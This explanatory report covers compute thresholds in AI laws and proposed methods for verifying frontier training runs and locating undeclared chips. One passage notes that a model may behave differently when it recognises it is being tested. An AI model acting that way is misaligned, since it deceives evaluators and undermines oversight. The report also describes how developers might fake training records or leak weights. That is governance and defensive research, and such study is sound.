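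The American laws count compute used for reinforcement learning, so a model can now cross the threshold long after its first release. A developer might pre-train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, release it, and cross the threshold by adding 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning over the following year. With a system like Cursor's, which updates the model every few hours, this would happen during routine operations. It is also unclear how the threshold applies when two companies divide the work. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that this developer has used or intends to use. If one company pre-trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another added the same amount, the model would be over the threshold, but each company might argue that its own compute was not.

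Training totals also leave out the computing a model does when it answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and it can often solve harder problems by writing more of them. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 10¹² parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to write 100,000, but its training compute is the same in both cases. Developers can also improve results without more training by connecting models to software tools and to each other.

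### Whether to move the line up or down

Critics of a fixed compute threshold disagree about which way it should move. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Critics said its threshold of 10²⁶ operations would soon cover far more than frontier models, because compute keeps getting cheaper. In response, the bill's sponsors limited it to models that also cost at least $100 million to train. Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, say the threshold must fall as algorithms improve.

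Those who would raise the compute threshold and those who would lower it are both right, because they want it for different purposes. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a fixed threshold that starts at a fifth of the frontier will be below 1% of it after two years. Someone who wants to watch only the most advanced models, where unknown capabilities are most likely to appear, should raise the threshold. Someone who wants to stop anyone from building a model with a particular known capability, such as designing a pathogen, should lower it, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

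Supporters of compute thresholds reply that compute only has to identify the runs that deserve a closer look. The Institute for Law & AI, in comments to a Californian working group, calls compute thresholds an "excellent initial filter" and suggests combining them with capability tests, exemptions and regular revision. A developer planning a large run would notify the overseer, evaluators would test the model during training, and the results would determine which further duties applied. Starting with compute makes sense because it is known before training, while capability is known only afterwards.

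This kind of filter can exempt a harmless model that crosses the compute threshold, but it misses any dangerous model trained with less compute. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps if the Commission finds out about them. Regularly revising the threshold also helps, and California's technology department must report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need changing. But if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold that was right at one annual review will be almost three times too high by the next. An overseer who wants to track capabilities should probably set the threshold low and exempt more of the runs above it.

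### Covering the developer instead of the run

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly regulate AI companies instead of trying to define which models are dangerous. A company would be covered once its annual spending on AI research, or on compute, passed a certain amount. They estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, so a spending test could cover those firms and no others. The duties would then apply to everything the company did that affected risk, including how it guarded its algorithmic secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

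The approach is attractive when most of a developer's computing happens outside its final training runs, because it covers experiments, unreleased models and internal use, regardless of which model they involve or how much compute went into it. It also deals with the objection that better algorithms will let a known frontier company fall below the threshold.

Revenue is a poor way to identify these companies because a well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before it had any product or revenue. New York legislators have proposed a second law, often called RAISE Act 2.0, partly to deal with this. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, and would let a state office restrict their computing power. Anthropic would pass that amount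 in less than a month through its original contract with SpaceX alone.

The FRONTIER Act's tiers would leave part of the gap open. According to PolicyRisk, a developer would count as "large" only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months and had more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would not qualify. The top tier starts at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the newsletter writer amuse.

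Spending tests also have a weakness, because efficiency gains lower cost as well as compute. A new company that copied the leaders' methods could build last year's frontier model for a fraction of what they paid. Once a company is covered, someone still has to decide which of its thousands of runs need attention. This may not matter much for disclosure, since a company can report on all its work together. But a rule that required permission for individual runs would need some measure of each run in addition to the company's spending.

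### Measuring the model: capability scores and perplexity

Capability thresholds try to measure directly what a model can do. An overseer could use a specific test, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network, or an index like Epoch AI's, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Either would reflect gains from better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But a benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, and an index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. Results also depend on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and a developer facing a cap has a reason not to test thoroughly.

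In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a simpler measure. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. For each token, the evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity of a text with N tokens is

−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability given to the first token, and so on. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, its log-perplexity would be 0.92. Perplexity itself is e raised to that power, here 2.5, which means that on average the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction scores 0 on the logarithmic scale.

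Pachocki made the proposal in OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further capabilities of this importance at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading models' written reasoning.

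Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not become looser as algorithms improved. A developer that found a way to train twice as efficiently would reach the limit with half the compute. Developers can also measure perplexity repeatedly during pre-training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit.

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't reflect advances outside pre-training, such as written reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity. Finally, no one knows the lowest possible score, because part of any text is unpredictable. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in the score could represent a large improvement in the model.

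The third weakness seems the most serious for anyone who wants to set a limit. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although its models improved enormously. Nearly all the improvement came from later training and the move to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, the limit would have let most of that progress through. Scores have fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be a better guide to capabilities in 2027 than it was in 2024. But a limit on pre-training alone would give developers a reason to put even more effort into the stages it doesn't cover.

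Making scores comparable is easier. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and a model with longer tokens has more text to predict at each step. Suppose one model divides a passage of 4,000 bytes into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while another divides it into 800 tokens and has 1.0. Both total 800 for the passage, so they predict it equally well, even though the first has a better score per token. Dividing the total by the passage's length in bytes gives both models the same score, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that developers report scores in this form. Microsoft has scored its MAI-2 base model at 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, which it could do because the model uses the same tokens as OpenAI's and OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the text.

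That text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, so outsiders can't check the scores, and a rival that trained on less code would score worse without necessarily being less capable. A shared limit would need a common test text that someone keeps secret from the developers so they can't train on it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers have also cautioned that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Anthropic had published no equivalent figures when Zvi wrote, and Zvi suggests that securities law may prevent it from doing so until mid-December because it has just listed its shares.

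### A call for limits without a number

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that developers should limit how far AI surpasses human intelligence, even if it is aligned, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the test for the first would be whether people could still monitor the models.

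OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international authority to inspect any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute, and suggested tracking compute as a practical way to begin. The new essay favors perplexity combined with other evaluations. It also says OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its competitors were following comparable standards.

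Neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman say where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the later essay also leaves out who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman described it as a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Until developers agree on a figure and how to measure it, nobody can say whether a particular training run would break the limit.

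## Checking what a declared training run did

After developers agree on a compute limit, each developer is still the only one who knows whether its training run stayed below that limit. Researchers call the developer the prover, because it makes a claim about its run. The outsider who tests the claim is the verifier, which might be a regulator, an auditor chosen by several rival companies, or a foreign government. The verifier needs to find out how much compute the run used, and perhaps what data went into it, without taking away the data or the model's weights (its parameters).

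*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared training runs from checking that there are no undeclared ones. A verifier has to do both, because a developer could report one run honestly while training another model on a secret cluster.

Verifiers re-run short stretches of the training and compare the results with the developer's. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and the verifier would need all of the developer's code and data. The results also wouldn't match, even if the declaration were accurate. Chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that can vary, each order rounds the total slightly differently, and the differences grow over many thousands of steps. Over a short stretch, the differences stay small.

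### Shavit's design

Most of this field grew out of a design in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Shavit assumes that the prover, the developer whose training run is being checked, will cheat only if it can still appear honest, so a good chance of detection is enough to deter it.

The design relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program computes from files. Any change to a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A developer that hands over a file's hash makes what cryptographers call a commitment. The developer can't later swap the file for another one, and the verifier learns nothing about the contents in the meantime.

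The check then works as follows:

1. During the run, each chip's built-in software pauses at random moments and hashes the part of the model's weights that the chip holds in memory. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If the moments were predictable, the developer could load false weights just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of these.
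3. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips for tampering and reads the hashes they recorded. The developer must supply a transcript that accounts for each one.
4. The verifier picks some segments of the run, each lying between two neighbouring checkpoints. A computer loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, trains on the declared data for the declared number of steps, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.
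5. If the segments match, the verifier uses the transcript to answer its real question, such as how much compute the run took or whether the data included a forbidden kind.

The match in step 4 is approximate. If W is the declared checkpoint and W′ is the result of the re-run, the segment passes when

‖W′ − W‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small allowance for rounding differences.

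The re-running happens on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides accept, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer loads the real files, the cluster confirms that they match the hashes, and the only output is "passed" or "failed". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that partial re-running of this kind can verify practically every property of a training run.

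The verifier can estimate total compute from the transcript, in floating-point operations, as roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. A developer could try to make a long run look small by reporting it as several short ones, each starting from the previous run's final weights. Shavit would require every run to begin with random weights generated from a short seed, so that the verifier can confirm it doesn't continue an earlier run. Reinforcement learning for a language model normally starts from a pre-trained model, so the transcript would have to cover the pre-training too.

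Step 4 comes from proof-of-learning, a method computer scientists proposed in 2021 to let people prove they had trained a model themselves. Others soon found ways to produce false records that passed the test. Shavit's version of the problem is harder, because the prover has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more on a convincing fake than the run cost. Shavit left the search for a provably reliable test to later researchers.

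The verifier has some advantages. It can keep part of its testing method secret, as nuclear inspectors do, and it can make the developer commit to its data and settings before training, when nobody knows what weights the chips will record. Committing to data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data during training. For a system like Cursor's, which learns from users' reactions, a verifier could re-run an update to check that it followed from the recorded reactions, but the re-run could not show that users had really reacted that way. These gaps matter more now than in 2023 because reinforcement learning uses a much larger share of the compute.

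### How many segments to re-run

If a share s of the segments is false, and the verifier re-runs k segments at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a fraction s of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. When 1% of the segments are false, re-running 300 gives a chance of about 95%, and re-running 459 raises it to 99%. These numbers are almost the same whether the run has ten thousand segments or ten million, so sampling suits very large runs.

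Shorter segments take less compute to re-run but require more storage. Suppose a model with 10¹² parameters trains for a million steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, there are 10,000 segments, and re-running 300 of them takes 3% of the original compute. With a checkpoint every ten steps, re-running 300 segments takes 0.3%, but the developer has to store 100,000 checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, their weights fill 200,000 terabytes, and the other information needed to restart training takes several times that much space.

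The 95% figure depends on several assumptions. The developer must commit to every segment before the draw and must not be able to predict which ones the verifier will pick. Each segment must start where the previous one ended, or the developer could join pieces of different runs. A false segment must fail whenever the verifier re-runs it. If only half of the false segments fail when re-run, the chance of catching the developer falls from 95% to 78%.

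Checks must also pass segments that the developer reported honestly. If hardware faults cause one in a thousand of these segments to fail, an honest developer will fail at least one of 300 checks about 26% of the time. A verifier should therefore repeat a failed segment on other machines before accusing the developer.

Sampling is much better at catching large lies than small ones. If the rule limits total compute, a developer gains little by misreporting 1% of its run. But if the rule bans a certain kind of training data, even a small amount may do harm. A developer that used forbidden data in ten of 100,000 segments would pass 300 checks about 97% of the time.

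The same arithmetic gives the number of chips to inspect in Shavit's step 3. A company with 100,000 H100s that spread a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP over a year would need about 4,000 of them at full speed, or 4% of the total. If each chip records its weights every ten days on average, an inspector who picks a chip at random has a little under a 4% chance of finding evidence of the run, and about 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding it. A run as small as GPT-3's would require about 24,000 inspections. Strictly, the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a record from the first half of a run would also fit one that stopped before reaching the limit.

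### Tests on small models

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tried the sampling formula on three kinds of neural network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters each. The chance of catching a wholly invented segment roughly matched the prediction. They also looked for a test that needed less computation because it examined only statistics about the run, such as the size of each update. It caught some kinds of tampering, but when a forger copied statistics from a genuine run, none of their statistical detectors could tell the result from honest training, and only re-running exposed it.

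The system rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. Checking took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mainly because the verifier trained its own reference model to set the allowance for rounding. That would be too much for a frontier run. The spot-checks themselves took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, so a frontier verifier would need to set the allowance another way and then rely on the spot-checks.

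*OVIG* (2026) describes a similar scheme for a company that trains a model on a customer's behalf. The trainer commits to its checkpoints after the run, and a committee replays randomly chosen intervals. The committee can do this because the entire training task is public, a condition that a frontier developer would not accept.

The largest test, in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), used language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At every update, the paper's software computes a compact fingerprint of the weights and adds it to a signed chain of records that nobody can alter later without breaking the chain. It also replays occasional updates to check that the declared procedure produced them. Anyone who cheats must either change many weights at once, which the replays are likely to catch, or leave a trace in the fingerprint. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the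 software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

This system works, but it still requires a good deal of trust. The practical version depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify it. That may be reasonable for the intended use, which is helping academics compare results fairly. A frontier company would have far more to gain from breaking the program, and a government more still. The overhead is also high. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than 20%, and 19% would add almost six days to a 30-day run.

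### Recording the traffic instead of trusting the chips

Chips that record the weights they hold are useful only to a verifier that trusts them. A foreign government might not, because someone could alter a chip's design at the factory in ways that are extremely hard to detect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) instead proposes recording what passes through the cables between a data centre and the outside world.

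The device overwrites the parts of each message where a sender could hide information, evens out the timing, hashes the content, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter, a passive part with no processor, gives the developer a copy of that signal, so the developer can confirm that nothing else is sent. When the device needs a random number, each side supplies one and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the result. Each side therefore needs to trust only its own electronics.

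Afterwards, the verifier picks hashes at random. The developer has to supply the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the output gives the same hash. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The developer has to keep the original data, but storage is cheap. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed would require storing 1.26 million terabytes a year, on about €22.5 million of hard drives. They consider this estimate pessimistic, and it is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. At the same price per drive, storing the weights of the 100,000 checkpoints in the earlier example would cost about €3.6 million.

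The main limitation in checking a training run is that the chips exchange enormous amounts of data inside the building, and none of it crosses the outer cables. The device can make it hard to get a secretly trained model out, but it doesn't prevent the training. Cankaya and colleagues plan further recorders for the internal network. Until those exist, the method is best suited to showing that a data centre declared as serving customers is doing so.

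The method's worst known weakness is that a model's outputs normally vary slightly, and a dishonest developer could hide information in those variations. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would fix this, because any variation would then reveal cheating. Cankaya and colleagues point to software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that already does this for a frontier model, apparently with little loss of speed.

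Nobody has built the complete device, but stock exchanges and military networks already use many of its parts. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. Specialists would still need to test the device's security by attacking it, and guards or sensors would be needed to make sure that no other connection leaves the building.

### Proving a run without showing it

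A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. A developer could use one to prove that its compute use stayed below a limit without disclosing its data, weights or design. This would not require a trusted cluster.

The difficulty is that such proofs would multiply the computing needed for training by about 500,000, according to an estimate by Baker and colleagues. Existing systems also replace the chips' arithmetic with a simplified version, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one that took place. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by covering only updates to a small set of added parameters, and it combines the proofs of the individual steps. That may suit a company that adapts someone else's model, but it doesn't cover a frontier run.

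In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a more ambitious plan in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They would prove only randomly chosen parts of the run, using the chips' actual arithmetic. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its design, data and starting weights. During training, the chips hash intermediate results, and an auditor's devices record the traffic between machines as independent evidence. The auditor then picks a step to check, the developer repeats it on its own chips, and a proof shows that the values match the hashes and that the sampled calculations are correct. If 1% of the entries in a table of results were wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would miss the error with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

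The scheme can also enforce a compute limit directly. Each proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + compute used in step t

The developer declares a maximum at the start. If F(t) exceeds it, no valid proof exists for that step or any later one. The limit doesn't stop the machines, but the developer can't hide that it went over.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the overhead comes from making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model. The final proof would be about 200 kilobytes. The estimate leaves out one common way of splitting a model across chips, for which the repeatable settings currently reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%.

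The paper lists 13 unsolved problems, although its title describes verification as possible. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of each training step that calculates the corrections, for a model with as few as a million parameters. If that fails, the protocol would need to be redesigned. The plan also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include many recent frontier models. The paper's estimate for a proof of concept is about 36 months, which means mid-2029 if everything goes well.

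### A second processor beside the chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a small processor that monitors an AI chip from inside the same sealed case. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out the idea in *Interim Report* (2024), and Aarne and Petrie later used it in their model of agreements between two powers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this device the guarantee processor. It sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can examine all the data and instructions going in or out.

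To check a training run, each guarantee processor would count its chip's operations, record hashes of the data, and sign a statement that nobody could forge. Combining the statements from the whole cluster would give the run's total compute. The processors could also confirm that a run had avoided certain data or training methods. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the AI chip.

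A FlexHEG could also go well beyond verification by blocking a computation that breaks a rule, or one that several parties haven't approved. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open to inspection, and would let the processor send information out only with the owner's permission. Rule changes would need signatures from several parties, so that no government could secretly turn the device into a spying tool.

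The guarantee processor is hard to engineer. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), it must be fast enough for its calculations, have a reliable clock, and resist an attacker who gets through the case. Ansari adds that the processor concentrates all the protection in one place, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip down. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported work on a demonstration unit costing less than $5,000, most of it for the AI chip, but the unit was not meant to meet the full security requirements.

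Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and build into chips, then another four years to reach enough chips. Nvidia already sells chips with a simpler protected mode that can certify what software is running. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that this mode didn't yet work across many chips at once, so it could certify a small test but not a frontier run.

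### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can show | What the verifier learns | Cost to the developer | Tests so far | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments | The declared data and settings produced the declared weights | Hashes, and a pass or fail | Up to 19% more time in one prototype, plus storage | Models of up to 2 billion parameters | Works on small models |
| Recording traffic | Declared work explains what entered and left the building | Hashes and their timing | Storage below 1% of the data centre's cost | No hardware test | Design using mostly existing parts |
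| Zero-knowledge proofs | Sampled steps followed the declared procedure and stayed under a compute limit | The model's approximate size and number of layers | 2% to 10% of the training cost (estimate) | Parts of the method only | Proof of concept around 2029 |
| FlexHEG | Compute, data and methods, as far as the processor can measure them | Signed statements about the run | Unknown | Low-cost demonstration unit | Several years, then replacement of existing chips |

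The best method depends on who distrusts whom. A national regulator could start by re-running segments, because it can demand documents, punish false ones and tolerate some uncertainty about whether a transcript matches what the chips did. Rival governments would want evidence that withstands an attack by the other's intelligence service, and none of the four methods can provide that yet. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around all the technical methods until these are developed and tested much further. They recommend combining several with whistleblowers and interviews, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

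### Trade secrets and theft

Developers have good reason to worry about what a check might expose, because a training transcript contains nearly everything a competitor would need to copy the model, including the order of the data and all the settings. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power with whoever collects it.

Re-running only a sample of training segments protects the training data better than it protects the weights. Re-running 300 segments out of 10,000 exposes only 3% of the data, but each segment starts from a complete copy of the weights, and a checkpoint from the last week of training is almost the finished model. A trusted cluster that handled checkpoints from every major developer would be one of the most valuable targets in the world for thieves.

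Shavit proposes giving the cluster no network connection and nowhere to keep data after a test. A thief would have to be on site during the test, and the verifier would take away only a one-word result. The cluster could also sit in the developer's building so that the weights never leave, but the verifier would then need to check that the developer hadn't tampered with it. Under the zero-knowledge plan, the developer does all the re-running itself, so nobody has to decide who guards the cluster. That is a large part of the plan's appeal, even though it is a long way off.

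If a hash covers something short and predictable, such as a single word, the verifier can work it out by hashing every likely word and checking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues deal with this by hashing longer stretches of traffic together, which leaves too many possibilities to try.

Every method reveals something about the training run, because a check is useful only if the verifier learns something from it. To enforce a compute limit, the verifier needs to know only whether the run stayed within the limit, not the exact amount of compute used. If it also wants to know whether the data was safe or the model was tested properly, someone has to define "safe" and "properly", and the developer will have to let a program or a person inspect the run much more closely.

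## Finding computing power that was not declared

Even perfect checks on declared training runs would miss a run on a secret cluster. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into confirming four claims: that declared runs happened as described, that they followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. Someone who wants to cheat will violate whichever claim is hardest to check. If inspectors catch 99% of false declarations but only 10% of hidden clusters, a determined cheat will use a hidden cluster and face a 10% chance of being caught.

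Checking that known data centres did only the declared work is largely bookkeeping. An auditor adds up the chip-hours of all the declared work and compares the total with what the chips in the building did, estimated from power meters or similar sensors. A company with a million H100s has 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run on 100,000 of them for the whole month takes 72 million. If the auditor's estimate is off by 5%, the error could hide 36 million chip-hours, or half of such a run.

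Hidden data centres are a much smaller worry with a few American companies than with a foreign government. An American developer buys or rents its chips from a handful of suppliers, which keep records for their own reasons. Utilities bill it for electricity, lenders ask what they are financing, and employees can resign and talk to a regulator or a newspaper. A court can order any of them to hand over what they know. A government can own the utility, classify the site, refuse entry to inspectors and imprison anyone who talks. American companies that only wanted to check on each other could probably rely on audits and ordinary law, but an agreement with China would need a way to find undeclared computing power.

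### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. They also think that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips at present. A registry could record each chip from the factory to its data centre.

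Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million H100s working together could still perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, but a cluster that size would need about a gigawatt of power, which would make it extremely difficult to hide.

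Knowing who bought a chip is not enough to establish where it is now. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that it had smuggled some of them to China, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The investigators knew the seller, the buyer and the product from the start. Even so, the Commerce Department did not add the company to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

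### Checking where a chip is

A location check works by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip is at most

d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within one thousandth of a second puts the chip no more than 150 kilometres from the server. Networks add delays of their own, and the best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays. That is good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. A well-resourced adversary might also be able to fake a location.

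On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its location software, Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a tiny part of the world's stock, and Voltgrid News reports that its signed replies work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

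Location checks cannot show who is using a chip, so they would miss a Chinese developer renting one in Malaysia. Identifying the user requires the cloud company's customer records. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator may also need a licence before it starts serving such a customer with chips it already has.

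### Bills in Congress

Congress is close to requiring location checks for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. The text that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the department a year to do this and lets it choose between methods such as site inspections and location signals. Rehman objects that the text specifies only "periodic" inspections, which need not be surprise visits.

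In March, the chip industry's trade association called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Rep. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to add it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law, though they had not by 5 December. The White House has signalled that it will support some of them, including chip tracking, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's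 truce*.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location or inventory checks on exported AI chips | Cleared for the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Restrict sales of chip-making tools to China | Cleared for the defence bill |
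| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled chips | House has passed it |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who report illegal chip exports | Senate has passed it |

These bills are meant to keep American technology out of China. The US government would learn more about where exported chips are, but nothing about what anyone trains on them. The location checks would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, so China would learn nothing about American training runs either.

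### Power, cooling and satellite images

A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, and its cooling equipment looks far too big for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Anyone can buy satellite images without the developer's consent, but getting electricity records requires the utility's help. A steady load of 10 megawatts might also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory.

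Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis.

The lower the compute limit, the less time an overseer has to find an undeclared site. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a month to reach 10²⁵ and three days to reach 10²⁴. An overseer enforcing a 10²⁶ limit would have most of a year to notice the site, but under a 10²⁴ limit the run would probably be over before anyone had looked at images of the site. The low caps in some proposed treaties would therefore be much harder to enforce than high ones, even if governments agreed to them.

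### People who know

Building and running a secret data centre takes a lot of people, and any of them might report it. Scher (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026) considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways of finding covert projects, and neither needs new technology. The usual model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial crime, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, because a reward alone would not protect them from imprisonment.

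The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer the same percentages to people who report illegal chip exports. It would also forbid employers to retaliate and require the government to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Act would not reward an engineer for reporting an undeclared training run in California unless the chips had also been exported illegally.

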